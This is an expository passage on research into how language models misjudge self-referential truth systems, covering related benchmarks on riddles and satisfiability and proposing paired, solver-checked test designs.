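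Bae looked for an explanation inside the models. Each model's space of internal states has a direction that separates true from false statements of arithmetic. When the model finished reading the question, its state along this direction partly revealed the correct answer for the grounded twins but not for the circular systems. Almost all of this difference came from twins solvable in one step. For twins that needed two to four steps, the state hardly revealed the answer either, yet the models still answered "inconsistent" 31.0 points more often for the matching circular systems than for the twins. The missing signal therefore does not explain the wrong verdicts.

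Bae concludes that the models treat a truth value as contradictory when they cannot settle it by following references, and that self-reference alone is not the cause. The first claim fits the results well, but the second is less certain because every circular system in the main experiment was also ungrounded. Only a smaller set of 64 sentences in ordinary language separates self-reference from ungroundedness. In that set, the models answered "inconsistent" 23.4 points more often for ungrounded self-referential sentences than for grounded ones with the same truth value. The difference was 37.5 points for false sentences and 9.4 for true ones. One ungrounded false sentence is "This sentence and its negation are both true", which a model could plausibly call inconsistent whether or not it is grounded.

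### What the strongest models can do

There seem to be no published results for the strongest 2026 models on Bae's systems, and they may not do as badly as these four. Even among the four, the smallest model was by far the most accurate. Six utterances have only 64 possible assignments of truth values, so a model that reasons at length could list them all, and one that can run programs could check them instantly. Bae notes that models trained to reason about knights and knaves may behave differently.

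Strong models can still make similar mistakes elsewhere. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared riddles with matched questions without a trick. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8 per cent of the riddles correctly but only 30.1 per cent of the plain questions, where it often looked for a nonexistent trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.8 and 91.1 per cent. Finding a trick in a plain question is much like finding a paradox in a solvable system, although these questions do not involve self-reference. The gap between the two models is a reason not to generalise from one strong model to another.

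Models can also miss contradictions. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) gave 12 models lists of clauses and asked whether all the clauses could be true together. Many models tended to answer yes, whatever the clauses were. GPT-5 did well on small problems but got worse as the number of variables grew. A model may therefore miss contradictions in plain clauses even if it is too quick to find them in statements about truth.

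### Designing a better test

A test that contains only paradoxes cannot detect either habit, because a model that always answers "paradox" gets full marks. We need systems that look alike but have different numbers of solutions. Changing what C says in the example above is enough:

| C says that | Solutions |
|---|---|
| A is true | none |
| A is false and B is true | A and B true, C false |
| A is false | A and B true, C false; or A and B false, C true |

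A model that answers "inconsistent" for all three systems in the table gets one right. Zhang and colleagues avoid giving credit for such habits by testing models on pairs of almost identical formulas, one solvable and one not, and counting a pair only if the model gets both right. If the three systems were scored together in the same way, a model that always answered "inconsistent" would score zero.

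The non-circular twins should stay, since without them we cannot tell whether models struggle with cycles or with logic in general. It would also help to add systems that are circular but grounded. For example, suppose A says "1 + 1 = 2, or B is false", and B says "A is true". The references form a cycle, but A is true whether or not B is, so B is true as well. If models called such systems inconsistent too, that would be evidence against Bae's view that self-reference alone is not the cause.

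The instructions have to specify the logic. In Kripke's theory, the three utterances in the original example have no truth value, so "undefined" would be a reasonable answer if the prompt did not limit the answers to true and false.

The test items should also be new, because the famous ones may be in the models' training data. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I do not believe it", which could be true but are absurd to assert. The models judged these sentences by recalling a rule about the puzzle, which the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. A model might similarly recognise the liar paradox without being able to work out an unfamiliar system of the same kind.

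A solver can produce the answers to any number of new puzzles. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes the method for knights and knaves puzzles, with one true-or-false variable for each character and one constraint for each statement. Bae checked the constraint twins both by going through every assignment and by using a standard solver. Computing the answers also avoids relying on another language model as judge, which might share the mistakes of the models it is judging.

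For the strongest models, the systems should also be larger. Thirty utterances have over a billion possible assignments, too many for a model to write out, although a solver can usually handle a system this size very quickly. Testing models with and without a solver would separate the ability to translate circular statements into constraints from the ability to reason about them unaided.
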